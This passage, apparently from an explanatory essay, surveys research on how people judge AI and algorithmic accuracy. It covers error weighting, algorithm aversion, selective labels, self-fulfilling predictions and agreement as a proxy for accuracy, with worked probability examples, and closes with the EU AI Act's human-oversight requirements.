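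The first study, with 302 participants, did not mention any accuracy figure. Participants who favoured gun control were again more likely to go on believing the claim, but they rated the fact-checker about as reliable as everyone else did. The slope was −0.02, with a margin of error small enough that chance does not easily explain the difference from −0.18. One possible reason is that participants in this study wrote down how accurate they expected the fact-checker to be before they saw its verdict. Their guesses averaged 70% but ranged from zero to 100%, and people who guessed high also tended to give high ratings afterwards. Committing to a number may have made them less inclined to mark the system down for a single answer they disliked. This is only a guess, because the two studies also recruited people from different websites. An employer could test it with little effort by asking staff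 to estimate a new system's accuracy before its first prediction.

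## Which errors people weigh most

The Beta-binomial model counts all errors equally. If the courier firm's system is right about 22 of 30 parcels, the manager's estimate of its accuracy should be the same whichever eight it got wrong. In practice, people often think less of a system that fails on cases they find easy. This can mislead them, because a case that is easy for a person may not be easy for a machine, though some errors do deserve more weight than others.

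### Errors that people notice

In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) gave participants 30 sentences that shoppers had written about either a laptop or a jacket. Each sentence came with a label naming one of the two products, and participants said whether they thought the label was correct. Ten sentences were easy, meaning that everyone in an earlier test had recognised the product. Ten were difficult, and ten were practically impossible, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". At the end, participants estimated how many labels had been correct.

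The researchers made up the labels, so they could choose where the errors fell. Three groups of 45 people each saw eight wrong labels, and a fourth group saw none.

| Wrong labels | Real accuracy | Labels accepted | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, on easy sentences | 73% | 64% | 66% |
| Eight, on difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | 73% |
| Eight, on impossible sentences | 73% | 86% | 78% |
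| None | 100% | 89% | 82% |

People judged a set of labels with eight errors to be 16 points less accurate than a flawless set when the errors were on easy sentences, but only 4 points less accurate when they were on impossible ones. The actual difference was 27 points, so people gave even the obvious errors too little weight.

An auditor with the outcomes would find eight errors in each of the three records, but participants never learned the right answers, so they could hold an error against the labels only if they noticed it. Those who saw errors on the impossible sentences accepted 67% of the labels on those ten sentences, although only two were right. The table gives little support to Papenmeier and colleagues' suggestion that obvious errors may also come to mind more easily afterwards. If they did, the people who saw them should have estimated a lower accuracy than the share of labels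 they had accepted, but their estimate was slightly higher. Most of the difference between the groups probably comes from whether people noticed the errors rather than how much weight they gave them.

### Human difficulty as a yardstick

Someone who sees every error may still learn more from some than from others. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge an AI much as a teacher judges a student. The model in the paper's 2025 revision has two parts.

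People assume that an AI has a single level of ability, θ, and that each task has a level of difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy. Designers of school tests make similar assumptions when they estimate students' proficiency.

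The second part concerns difficulty. People know which tasks are hard for other people but not which are hard for an AI, so they use one as a guide to the other:

perceived difficulty = λ · (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) · (difficulty for the AI)

Dreyfuss and Raux use the term "human projection" for people's tendency to judge how difficult a task is for an AI by how difficult it is for humans. The parameter λ measures this tendency, from 0, where people judge the difficulty for the AI correctly, to 1, where they rely entirely on the difficulty for humans.

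Suppose the courier firm's manager thinks the system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system predicts correctly for 90% of easy parcels, such as those in a van that has broken down, and 60% of hard ones, which are travelling normally. A weak system predicts correctly for 60% of easy parcels and 20% of hard ones. The table shows what the manager should expect after seeing a single prediction.

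| What the manager has seen | Chance of being right about the next easy parcel | Chance of being right about the next hard parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 40% |
| Right about a hard parcel | 83% | 50% |
| Right about an easy parcel | 78% | 44% |
| Wrong about a hard parcel | 70% | 33% |
| Wrong about an easy parcel | 66% | 28% |

An error on an easy parcel lowers the manager's estimate for hard parcels from 40% to 28%, a larger drop than an error on a hard parcel causes. These changes are correct if the manager is right about which parcels are hard for the system. If the system is equally good at both kinds, an error on an easy parcel is no more informative than any other error.

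### Mathematics questions

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test, and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered over 82% of the questions correctly, and did about as well on questions that most people failed as on those that nearly everyone got right. That version is long out of date, but it suited an experiment about people's expectations because its performance was unrelated to how hard people found the questions.

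In the main experiment, 911 participants each tried to answer ten of the questions and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. Their average estimate, 80%, was close to ChatGPT's actual accuracy. But their estimates were too high for the easiest questions, at about 90%, and too low for the hardest, at 65%. Another 222 participants made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person, and theirs fell from about 85% for the easiest questions to 30% for the hardest.

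The estimates for ChatGPT fell only about half as fast with difficulty as those for another person, which might mean that people only partly judge an AI by what humans find difficult. To check this, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the other person. These participants' estimates for that person fell with difficulty at nearly the same rate as the estimates for ChatGPT. At least some of the difference therefore seems to come from a belief that machines are better than people at mathematics.

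Participants then predicted ChatGPT's answer to one more hard question, saw how it had done on a different question, and revised their prediction. A success raised their estimates more if the question was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. Going by the reported slopes, a success on one of the hardest questions raised the estimate about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy question lowered it only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. The evidence that people give extra credit for success on hard questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give extra blame for failure on easy ones.

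Part of that difference may come from the study's design. Participants always had to predict the answer to a hard question, so they may have thought ChatGPT's result on another hard question was more relevant simply because the questions were alike. This would make success on a hard question more persuasive, but it would also make failure on one more damaging, which would partly hide how much more damage failure on an easy question does.

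Expecting a machine to do worse on harder questions is reasonable when nobody has said otherwise. Another experiment tested whether people drop this expectation when outcomes contradict it. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, either to an AI or to a randomly chosen person, and saw whether each choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who should answer ten new problems of each kind.

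| Who answers | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People answer the easy problems and the AI the hard ones | 14.4 |
| The AI answers everything | 13.2 |
| People answer everything | 10.1 |

According to the theory, someone who relies entirely on the human yardstick cannot settle on the best of these options. If they give the AI only hard problems, they see it beat people by a wide margin, conclude that it is more able, and give it the easy problems too. If they give it only easy problems, they see it do worse than people and stop using it, so they get no further evidence that could change their mind.

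Dreyfuss and Raux tried to weaken the comparison between the AI and people by changing how they described the AI. They presented it to some participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, and to others as a "black box". Among 117 participants, 34% of those shown Morgan gave it all the problems at the end, compared with 15% of those shown the black box. The black-box description also lowered people's expectations of the AI, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for that. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box again reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it did not lead more people to the best choice. Many of them had apparently misjudged which problems people find hard.

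Some people thus kept the habit even after seeing a record of 60 problems, although choosing the AI for everything meant losing only about one right answer in 20 here. The loss would be larger if the AI were much worse than people at the easy problems.

People apply other human standards besides difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Some of its answers were equally uninformative but differed in how closely they resembled what a person would expect to hear. The less similar answers reduced people's trust in the AI and their later use of it.

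### From one ability to another

The manager in the example expects a system that is good at one kind of parcel to be good at the other. People seem to make this assumption about AI generally. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also tended to overestimate the AI's performance relative to their own. The assumption that abilities are correlated could also explain why people carry their beliefs about a system from one task to the next.

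Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) tested how well such generalizations work. According to the summary in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants saw how a person or a language model had done on one task and guessed how the same person or model would do on another. They guessed well when the answers came from a person and poorly when they came from a language model. People presumably learn which abilities go together by watching other people, which would explain the difference.

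### When easy errors make little difference

If people always penalized errors on easy tasks, they would avoid tools that fail on simple tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

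The bidding rules made it sensible for participants to bid what they thought the chance was worth. Someone who expected success nine times out of ten should have bid up to 45 cents, and someone who expected it half the time up to 25. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids may have fallen so little because participants had to write their own instructions and could not be sure of doing it well.

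Whether the tool had failed on simple or complex diagrams made little difference to participants' bids. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment can't rule out an effect of about 3 cents, which would equal the effect of two more errors. In a questionnaire, however, failures on simple diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI more than failures on complex ones did.

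Dreyfuss and Raux's model can accommodate this result, though the two may seem to conflict. Suppose the manager sees two predictions, and the system is wrong about the easy parcel and right about the hard one. A strong system would do this 6% of the time (0.1 × 0.6) and a weak one 8% (0.4 × 0.2), so the chance that the system is strong is 6/14, or 43%. If the system is instead right about the easy parcel and wrong about the hard one, the figures are 36% and 48%, and the chance is again 43%. The failure on the easy parcel and the success on the hard one cancel out exactly in the Rasch model, the simplest model that test designers use, in which only the number of right answers matters for estimating ability. Other versions of the ability model would leave a difference.

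Everyone in the diagram experiment saw the same ten tasks, so people who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones. In the mathematics experiment, participants who revised their estimates saw only one result. This difference may explain the findings, but neither team tested it. If it does, an error on an easy task should lower people's opinion of a tool most when it is the only result they hear about, as when a colleague forwards a manager one absurd prediction.

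Anthis and colleagues offer a different explanation. The tasks appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so participants could easily see where the tool failed. They may not mind a tool that fails in unexpected places if they can tell where those places are. People rely on calculators without hesitation, though calculators are nothing like people, because they know what calculators can do.

### False alarms and misses

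Errors also differ in whether they are false alarms or misses. In research on contingency, people generally gave the two similar weight, less than they gave correct warnings and more than they gave correct all-clears. Participants in those experiments had little reason to prefer one kind of error to the other, but users of a real system usually have a reason to.

Papenmeier and colleagues describe a study by Kocielnik and others of an assistant that found meeting requests in emails and scheduled them. One version was tuned to avoid false alarms and another to avoid misses. Users thought the version that avoided false alarms was less accurate. Other researchers had argued, but not shown, that users generally object more to false alarms than to misses. That probably didn't hold here because users can quickly delete an unwanted appointment but may miss a meeting that was never added to their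 calendar. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that there is no general rule about which error people mind more, and that people weigh errors by their consequences.

The lending system described at the start made 15 false alarms and 5 misses among 100 borrowers. Another system with 5 false alarms and 15 misses would be just as accurate, at 80%. If refusing a good borrower costs the lender one unit and a default costs four, the first system's errors cost 35 units and the second's cost 65. A loan officer who reacts more strongly to misses is then right to prefer the first system, but the same reaction may lead the officer to misjudge how accurate the two systems are.

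How much weight people give an error also depends on whether they see it. A manager who follows up only the parcels with a warning sees the false alarms but none of the misses. If that manager complains about false alarms, the complaint may reflect how they check the system more than what the errors cost.

### Algorithm aversion

Perhaps the best-known claim in this field is that people forgive a person's errors more readily than a machine's. It comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three of the studies, participants used application data to forecast how well business students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information, and people's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's for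 the students and 90% to 97% larger for the states.

In four of the studies, participants first saw practice forecasts by the model, by a person, by both or by neither, along with the right answers. The person was the participant in three of these studies and someone else in the fourth. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. In all four studies, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Most of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model outperform the person, but they still chose it less often than people who hadn't seen its forecasts. In the fifth study, everyone saw both sets of forecasts, and participants were similarly reluctant to choose the model under three payment schemes.

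Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Confidence ratings from their largest study support this. Average confidence in the model was 3.75 out of 5 among people who had seen neither forecaster perform and 3.36 among those who had seen both. People's confidence in their own forecasts was about 2.9 in both groups.

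Participants' numerical estimates in the same study look different. They guessed how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right.

| | The model | The participant |
|---|---|---|
| Guess by people who had seen neither | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Guess by people who had seen both | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Actual number | 6.0 | 2.2 |

People who had seen the forecasts guessed about half as high for both the model and themselves as people who had not, so by this measure they were no harder on the model than on themselves. They were right to lower their expectations, and should have lowered them further. They still expected the model to do better than they would, but many made the mistake of turning it down in the final choice.

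People may weigh a model's errors more heavily than a person's partly because they expect people to improve. Participants thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If so, a person's past errors would be a poorer guide to the future than a model's. But participants in the largest study did not improve, with an average error of 8.3 ranks both in practice and in the forecasts that counted.

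Later research has narrowed the claim. When Herold and colleagues gave people identical sequences of successes and failures, participants reacted no more strongly to an AI's success rate than to a human's. In 2018, the three researchers who described algorithm aversion reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Anthis and colleagues also cite studies that found algorithm appreciation, a preference for an algorithm's judgment over a person's. They suggest that which one people prefer depends on whether the task seems objective or subjective, and whether people see the algorithm as a novice or an expert.

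The 2015 studies fit this narrower view better than the name "algorithm aversion" suggests. People who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecaster, so they had no general dislike of algorithms. Participants also seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves, although this comparison is between separate studies. Some of the aversion may therefore be a preference for one's own judgment.

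### When one error should count heavily

A strong reaction to a single error is reasonable if the error has very serious consequences or shows that the model has a fault likely to recur. Most of the model's errors in the student forecasts probably met neither condition. Its forecasts correlated with the outcomes at 0.53, which leaves nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained. When outcomes are this hard to predict, even an excellent model will often be wrong.

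Now suppose the courier firm's system gives no warning about a parcel in a depot that has been closed for a week. The manager thinks there is a 2% chance that the system has stopped receiving news of closures. A working system would miss one such parcel in 1,000, while a system without the news would miss half of them. After this one error, the chance of a fault is

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001)

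or about 91%. The manager should look for the fault at once, however good the system's record is. An error on an ordinary parcel would be much less alarming. If a working system is wrong about 20% of those and a faulty one about 25%, the chance of a fault rises only to 2.5%.

The closed-depot error is informative because a working system almost never makes it, not because the case is also easy for a person. ChatGPT 3.5 normally failed about a fifth of the easiest mathematics questions. If the courier firm's system normally missed a fifth of the parcels in closed depots, another such miss would raise the chance of a fault only to about 5%. To judge how seriously to take a silly mistake, the manager therefore needs to know how often this kind of system makes it when nothing is wrong.

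The manager can check other parcels from closed depots. If the system got most of those wrong too, it does have a fault with such parcels, but the fault may affect only a small share of its predictions. If these parcels are 3% of the total, getting every one wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most three percentage points. Until someone repairs the system, the manager can ignore its predictions for closed depots and keep using the rest.

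## Judging a system when outcomes are missing or altered by its predictions

The courier firm's manager can look up what happened to any parcel, whatever the system predicted about it. But an employer who uses a test score to choose staff never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done, and training may change how well the new hires perform. The employer's records can therefore make a worthless system look good, or the reverse. More careful counting can't correct this, because the outcomes needed for a fair comparison are missing.

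### How a useless score earns a good record

In a 1978 article in *Psychological Review*, Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why people stay confident in their own judgment when research so often finds it poor. Some studies of clinical judgment had even found that predictions were unrelated to outcomes. The explanation is partly that people get misleading feedback. How often their decisions seem to turn out well depends not only on the quality of their judgment, but also on how few cases they select, how common success is anyway, and what they do for the selected cases afterwards. Einhorn and Hogarth were writing about human judgment, but their argument also applies to automated scores.

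Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and 600 of them would succeed if hired. The employer hires the 100 who score highest on a test unrelated to job performance.

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Rejected | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The success rate is 60% in both rows, so ΔP is zero. If a high score counts as a prediction of success and a low one as a prediction of failure, the test classifies 420 of the 1,000 applicants correctly. But the employer sees only the top row, where 60 of 100 people did well, and never learns that 540 of the rejected applicants would also have done well.

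As with the late parcels during the strike, the figure of 60 reflects the base rate, not the test. If only 20% of the applicants were capable of succeeding, the same test would produce 20 successes, and the employer would probably abandon it.

Now suppose the test is useless, but the employer trains its new staff and the training raises the number of successes from 60 to 75. Without any training, a test that correlates with performance at about 0.23 would produce the same 75 successes, if scores and performance both follow a bell curve. The employer can't tell from its record whether its test is useful.

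Tracing the rejected applicants would solve only part of the problem. If all 900 found similar jobs without training, 540 would succeed, and the employer would compare their 60% success rate with the 75% rate among the people it hired. The resulting ΔP of 0.15 would come entirely from the training, since the test predicts nothing. To separate the two effects, the employer would also have to hire and train some people with low scores, about 75% of whom would succeed.

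Experience makes the mistake worse. Einhorn and Hogarth developed a model in which confidence depends on experience and on the frequency and importance of positive and negative feedback. An employer who has hired 100 people and seen 75 succeed can put the long-run success rate between 66% and 82% with 95% confidence. After 1,000 hires at the same success rate, the range narrows to 72–78%. The employer is right to be more confident about the success rate, but still can't tell from these outcomes whether the test helps identify better hires.

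### Outcomes recorded only for some decisions

Machine learning researchers use the term "selective labels problem" when an outcome, or label, is recorded only for cases that received a particular decision. For example, a court finds out whether a defendant will commit an offence while awaiting trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Similarly, a lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid.

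Suppose an employer knows that 60 of 100 hired applicants succeeded but doesn't know how the rejected applicants would have done. All of the rejected applicants might have succeeded, or none, so ΔP (the success rate of hired applicants minus that of rejected applicants) could be anything from −0.40 to 0.60.

Exceptions to the usual decision supply some outcomes, but these outcomes can be misleading. The lending system described at the start gave warnings about 30 borrowers, 15 of whom would default, and no warning about 70 others, 5 of whom would default. Suppose the lender usually refuses borrowers with warnings, but a loan officer interviews all 30 and approves the ten who seem safest. Two of the ten default, a rate of 20%, compared with the 50% that would have defaulted if all 30 had been approved.

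The record now shows a default rate of 20% after a warning and 7% without one, so ΔP appears to be 0.13 when it is really 0.43. The warnings look weak because the officer chose well when deciding which applicants with warnings should get loans. A director who concludes that the system overestimates the risk might also lend to the other 20 applicants, 13 of whom would default.

If the lender approved ten of the 30 at random instead, it would expect five defaults, with a 95% chance of between three and seven. This would give it a rough but unbiased estimate of the default rate among the 30. If each default costs the lender four units and each good loan earns one, five defaults and five good loans would lose it 15 units.

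### Predictions that change the outcome

Outcomes can mislead even when the lender or employer records all of them. A prediction is self-fulfilling if it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if it makes that outcome less likely. In the hiring example, an applicant with a high score gets a job that comes with training, and the training produces some of the success that the score seems to have predicted.

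Warnings are often meant to prevent the outcome they predict. Suppose the courier firm's system warns that 20 of 100 parcels will be late. If nobody acted, 16 of the 20 would be late, along with 8 of the other 80. Staff move the 20 parcels to a faster van, and 12 of those 16 arrive on time.

| | Late after a warning | Late without a warning | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 0.70 |
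| Staff rescue 12 parcels | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 0.10 |
| Staff rescue 15 parcels | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | −0.05 |

The more parcels the staff rescue, the more false alarms the manager counts. If they rescue 15, parcels with a warning are late less often than parcels without one, and the system seems worse than useless. The manager could avoid this by recording what staff did about each warning, although deciding which parcels would have been late would still take some judgment.

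A prediction may also change an outcome because the person it concerns hears about it. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested this with 566 people playing borrowers. An investor could either keep 10 units of money or give them all to the borrower, who would then receive 30 units and could send back any amount or nothing. For some borrowers, a machine-learning model used their questionnaire answers to predict whether they would return more than 10 units, which would leave the investor better off. The model was right 63% of the time on test data.

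Borrowers in these groups decided how much to return under each of the two possible predictions before learning which one the model had made. Some knew the investor would see the prediction, and others knew the investor would not. Another group heard nothing about predictions.

| Prediction | Average return if the investor saw it | Average return if the investor did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 units | 13.45 | 13.22 |
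| 10 units or less | 9.13 | 10.45 |
| No prediction | – | 12.15 |

Returns moved towards the prediction in all four cases, although the evidence is weaker where the investor had not seen the prediction. Most of the change came from borrowers whose behaviour the model had predicted wrongly. Bauer and Gill used a survey question about returning favours to estimate how each borrower would have behaved without a prediction. Cooperative borrowers returned an average of 13.73 units without a prediction, but 9.49 when the investor had seen a prediction of a low return. Less cooperative borrowers returned 9.41 without a prediction and 12.46 with a favourable one. Predictions that matched a borrower's type had no detectable effect.

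Telling people about the predictions made some come true that would otherwise have been wrong. Bauer and Gill report that accuracy was 19.4% higher when borrowers knew about a prediction the investor had seen than when neither was shown one. If that is a relative increase, it would raise a model's accuracy from, say, 60% to about 72%. An auditor who compared the predictions with the repayments would attribute all 72% to the model's ability to predict, even though about 12 points came from telling people the predictions.

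The effect may be smaller outside the experiment. A unit was worth only ten cents, and borrowers faced no penalty for keeping everything. Considering both predictions side by side may also have encouraged people to give different answers. The survey question was a rough guide to character, since it matched people's behavior only 63% of the time when there was no prediction.

The source of the prediction also mattered. When human experts made the unfavourable prediction and the investor invested anyway, borrowers returned 12.03 units, about as much as without a prediction. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers thought investors trusted experts more than algorithms, and so saw ignoring the experts as a kindness that deserved a reward.

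### When staff respond in an unexpected way

An organisation that knows how its staff respond to predictions could try to allow for the effect on outcomes, but staff may not respond as intended. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment in public employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. An algorithm predicted how many days each new job seeker would be unemployed, so that caseworkers could give early help to people at risk of a long spell. Caseworkers saw the predictions for only a random half of their cases. The analysis covered 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers.

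When caseworkers saw a prediction that a job seeker would be unemployed for 90 days or less, they were more likely to hold a second meeting within a month, although the designers had wanted the extra attention to go to other people. These job seekers found work sooner than similar people whose predictions were hidden from caseworkers. Their later earnings were about the same, so they had apparently not rushed into worse jobs. The extra meetings were most common when the caseworker had also expected a short spell of unemployment.

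Arni and Körtner explain this by the way supervisors judge caseworkers. If a job seeker who was predicted to find work quickly stays unemployed for a year, the caseworker can no longer blame a difficult case, so caseworkers have a reason to work harder to meet the prediction. When the prediction was hidden, caseworkers did not hold more meetings with people they expected to find work quickly, which counts against the simpler explanation that they prefer easy cases. The supervisor explanation fits the results but remains untested, because the experiment did not vary what supervisors could see.

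The algorithm predicted poorly, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. When its prediction was 100 days longer, job seekers stayed unemployed only about 4 days longer on average. Yet caseworkers who saw its short predictions helped make them come true. If they had given the extra help to people with long predictions, as the designers intended, those people might have found work sooner, and the algorithm would have seemed too pessimistic. The same predictions could have looked better or worse than they were, depending on how caseworkers reacted. The hidden predictions offer a fairer test because nobody could react to them.

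### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

Before any outcomes arrive, people may judge a system by how often it agrees with them, as a loan officer might with a new scoring system. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) report in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* that Lu and Yin (2021) found evidence that people treat agreement as a sign that an algorithm is reliable. Lu and Yin concentrated on cases where people were confident of their own answers, and used an algorithm that gave only yes-or-no predictions.

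Fogliato and colleagues studied cases where people were unsure. Participants read descriptions of criminal defendants and predicted whether police would arrest each one again within three years. They then saw an algorithm's prediction and could change their own. Of the first 15 cases, 10 were hard. The researchers had two models that were each right about 66% of the time overall but made opposite predictions in all 10 hard cases. They could switch between the models to make the algorithm agree with a participant's first answer on nine, five or one of those cases. After each case, half of the participants learned whether the defendant had been arrested again. Everyone then judged 15 more defendants without feedback.

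The results come from 493 people, after the researchers removed 369 who had failed attention checks. Earlier agreement with the algorithm had little effect on how much participants relied on it in the second set of cases. Without feedback, those who had agreed with it on five hard cases switched to its answer about 9 percentage points more often than those who had agreed with it on one. The evidence for this difference was weak across all cases but stronger for the hard ones. Agreement on nine cases did not increase reliance further. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that participants may have considered the algorithm redundant when it nearly always agreed with them.

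Agreement had a clearer effect on participants' confidence in their own ability. Without feedback, confidence was 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale after five agreements than after one, and perhaps slightly higher again after nine. With feedback, agreement had no detectable effect on confidence. Participants apparently took agreement as evidence of their own ability when they had no better evidence.

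Feedback also made people rely on the algorithm less. In the group that had experienced the least agreement, participants' final answers matched the algorithm's 76% of the time without earlier feedback and 66% with it. A likely reason is that on each hard case, one of the two models was wrong, so participants who received feedback saw the algorithm fail on roughly half of those cases.

Lu and Yin's result may be compatible with that of Fogliato and colleagues, who describe their weak effect on reliance as consistent with the earlier findings. Lu and Yin's effect presumably did not appear under all conditions. Whether people are confident or uncertain about a case could matter a great deal, because they learn much more from agreement when their own answers are usually right.

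### When agreement is informative

Suppose a person is right with probability *q* and a system with probability *a*, there are only two possible answers, and the two make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected share of agreement is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)

If the person is right 80% of the time (*q* = 0.8), a system with 90% accuracy should agree with them on 74% of cases, and a system that guesses should agree on 50%. The person can therefore learn something about the system from agreement alone. Agreement rises by 10 × (2*q* − 1) points for every 10 points of system accuracy, which is 6 points for this person and 0 for a person who guesses.

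Participants in the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues were right about 73% of the easy cases but only 45% of the hard ones. On the hard cases, an algorithm that kept agreeing with them was, if anything, slightly less accurate than one that kept disagreeing. Participants were therefore right not to rely much more on the algorithm that agreed with them, but they mistakenly became more confident in their own ability.

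The formula no longer works when the errors are related. The table compares three systems from the point of view of someone who is right 80% of the time.

| System | Accuracy | Agreement with the person | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90% | 74% | 97% |
| Independent errors | 80% | 68% | 94% |
| Same errors as the person | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Someone who ranked these systems by agreement would rank the third one highest, although it is no more accurate than the second and much less accurate than the first. It is also the least useful of the three, because it never corrects the person. Agreement on a particular case is a good reason to be more confident about it if the errors are independent, but not if they are shared.

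A person and a system are likely to make related errors when they use the same cues and leave out the same information, as with the loan officer who had never noticed guarantors, or when the system learned from people's decisions instead of from outcomes. A hiring system trained to imitate past managers will agree with current managers who think like them, whether or not the past managers' hires did well.

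Agreement can also arise because the person saw the system's answer first. In *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* (Koehler and Beauregard, 2006), some people estimated an unknown quantity before they saw an adviser's estimate, and others estimated it afterwards. The second group risked the "illusion of confirmation" in the title, because an estimate that the adviser has already influenced cannot independently confirm the advice. A loan officer who reads the warning before opening the profile runs the same risk. Fogliato and colleagues avoided the problem by asking people for a prediction before showing them the algorithm's.

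### Following advice and judging its source

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports that people did not simply ignore advice that contradicted a firm belief, even though they might be expected to if they trust systems that agree with them. A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information, here an AI whose workings participants did not know. The participants were 377 people in the United States, who were shown 160 photographs of faces. For each face, they estimated the chance that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 usable pairs of estimates.

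Participants left their estimate unchanged 79% of the time. On average, the size of the change depended on what they had believed before.

| First estimate that the person was over 21 | Recommendation | Average change towards the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Over 21 | 29 points |
| 90% or more | Under 21 | 20 points |
| Within 10 points of 50%, on the opposite side from the recommendation | Either | 8 points |
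| 90% or more | Over 21 | Under 1 point |

People therefore moved their estimates furthest when the advice contradicted an extreme belief, whereas under a simple application of probability theory they should have moved least. In these photographs, the AI recommended "over 21" for 82.5% of people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not. If its errors were unrelated to the participant's, this recommendation should have raised an estimated 2.5% chance that someone was over 21 to about 7%, and a 45% chance to about 69%. But participants' extreme estimates may have been overconfident. Their first estimates were on the right side of 50% only 62% of the time, while the AI's recommendations were right 76% of the time, so someone who felt almost certain may have had good reason to reconsider.

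Participants may have followed an AI's advice when it contradicted them and still trusted the AI less afterwards. Suppose a participant thinks that the AI is right 76% of the time, whatever the person's age, and gives this belief as much weight as ten observed cases. The participant is 97.5% sure that a person is under 21, but the AI recommends "over 21". By the method used earlier for the fact-checker, the participant should raise the estimated chance that the person is over 21 from 2.5% to about 8%, and lower the estimate of the AI's accuracy from 76% to about 70%. If the AI had recommended "under 21", the estimate of its accuracy should have risen to about 78%. Even a participant who raised the chance of "over 21" to 32%, as people with such beliefs did on average, should lower the estimate of the AI's accuracy to about 72%.

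Participants could have judged the AI better if they had seen outcomes, but they do not seem to have received any during the task. Kovach and colleagues describe each round as ending with the revised estimate, followed by the next photograph, and do not mention showing participants the person's true age. Participants learned whether they had won a bonus only after a closing survey. Half of them received a description of the AI that included its accuracy of about 76%, and they revised their estimates in much the same way as the others.

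Participants judged the AI itself only in the closing survey. Those who had been given its accuracy figure estimated it at 68% on average, and the others estimated it at 67%. The second group must have relied on their expectations of AI and on how often its recommendations seemed right to them, but the survey cannot show how much each influenced their estimates.

Whether people follow an AI's advice can be only loosely connected to how accurate they think it is. The 32 participants who never changed an estimate thought, on average, that the AI was right 62% of the time, compared with 68% among everyone else, a difference that chance could explain. Many of them may have trusted their own eyes more than the AI.

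Kovach and colleagues also checked what participants did after largely ignoring advice that contradicted a firm belief. Participants seemed to change their estimate less on the next photograph, but this link almost disappeared once the analysis controlled for other differences. One apparent mistake by the AI therefore seems to have had little effect on how people used its next recommendation. To find out whether the mistake changed their opinion of the AI, researchers would have to ask participants to estimate its accuracy after every round.

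## What these biases mean for people who oversee automated systems

Misjudging an AI cost the participants in these experiments a small bonus at most. The consequences can be much more serious for an overseer, someone responsible for checking a system's outputs who can override or stop it. Lawmakers increasingly rely on overseers to catch a system's mistakes about loans, jobs and arrests. How well overseers can do this depends on how many cases they see, what else they know about each case, and whether anyone collects the outcomes.

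### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The lender's scoring system and the employer's test would probably count as high-risk if they used AI, but the courier firm's warnings probably would not.

The law's text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to:

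- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

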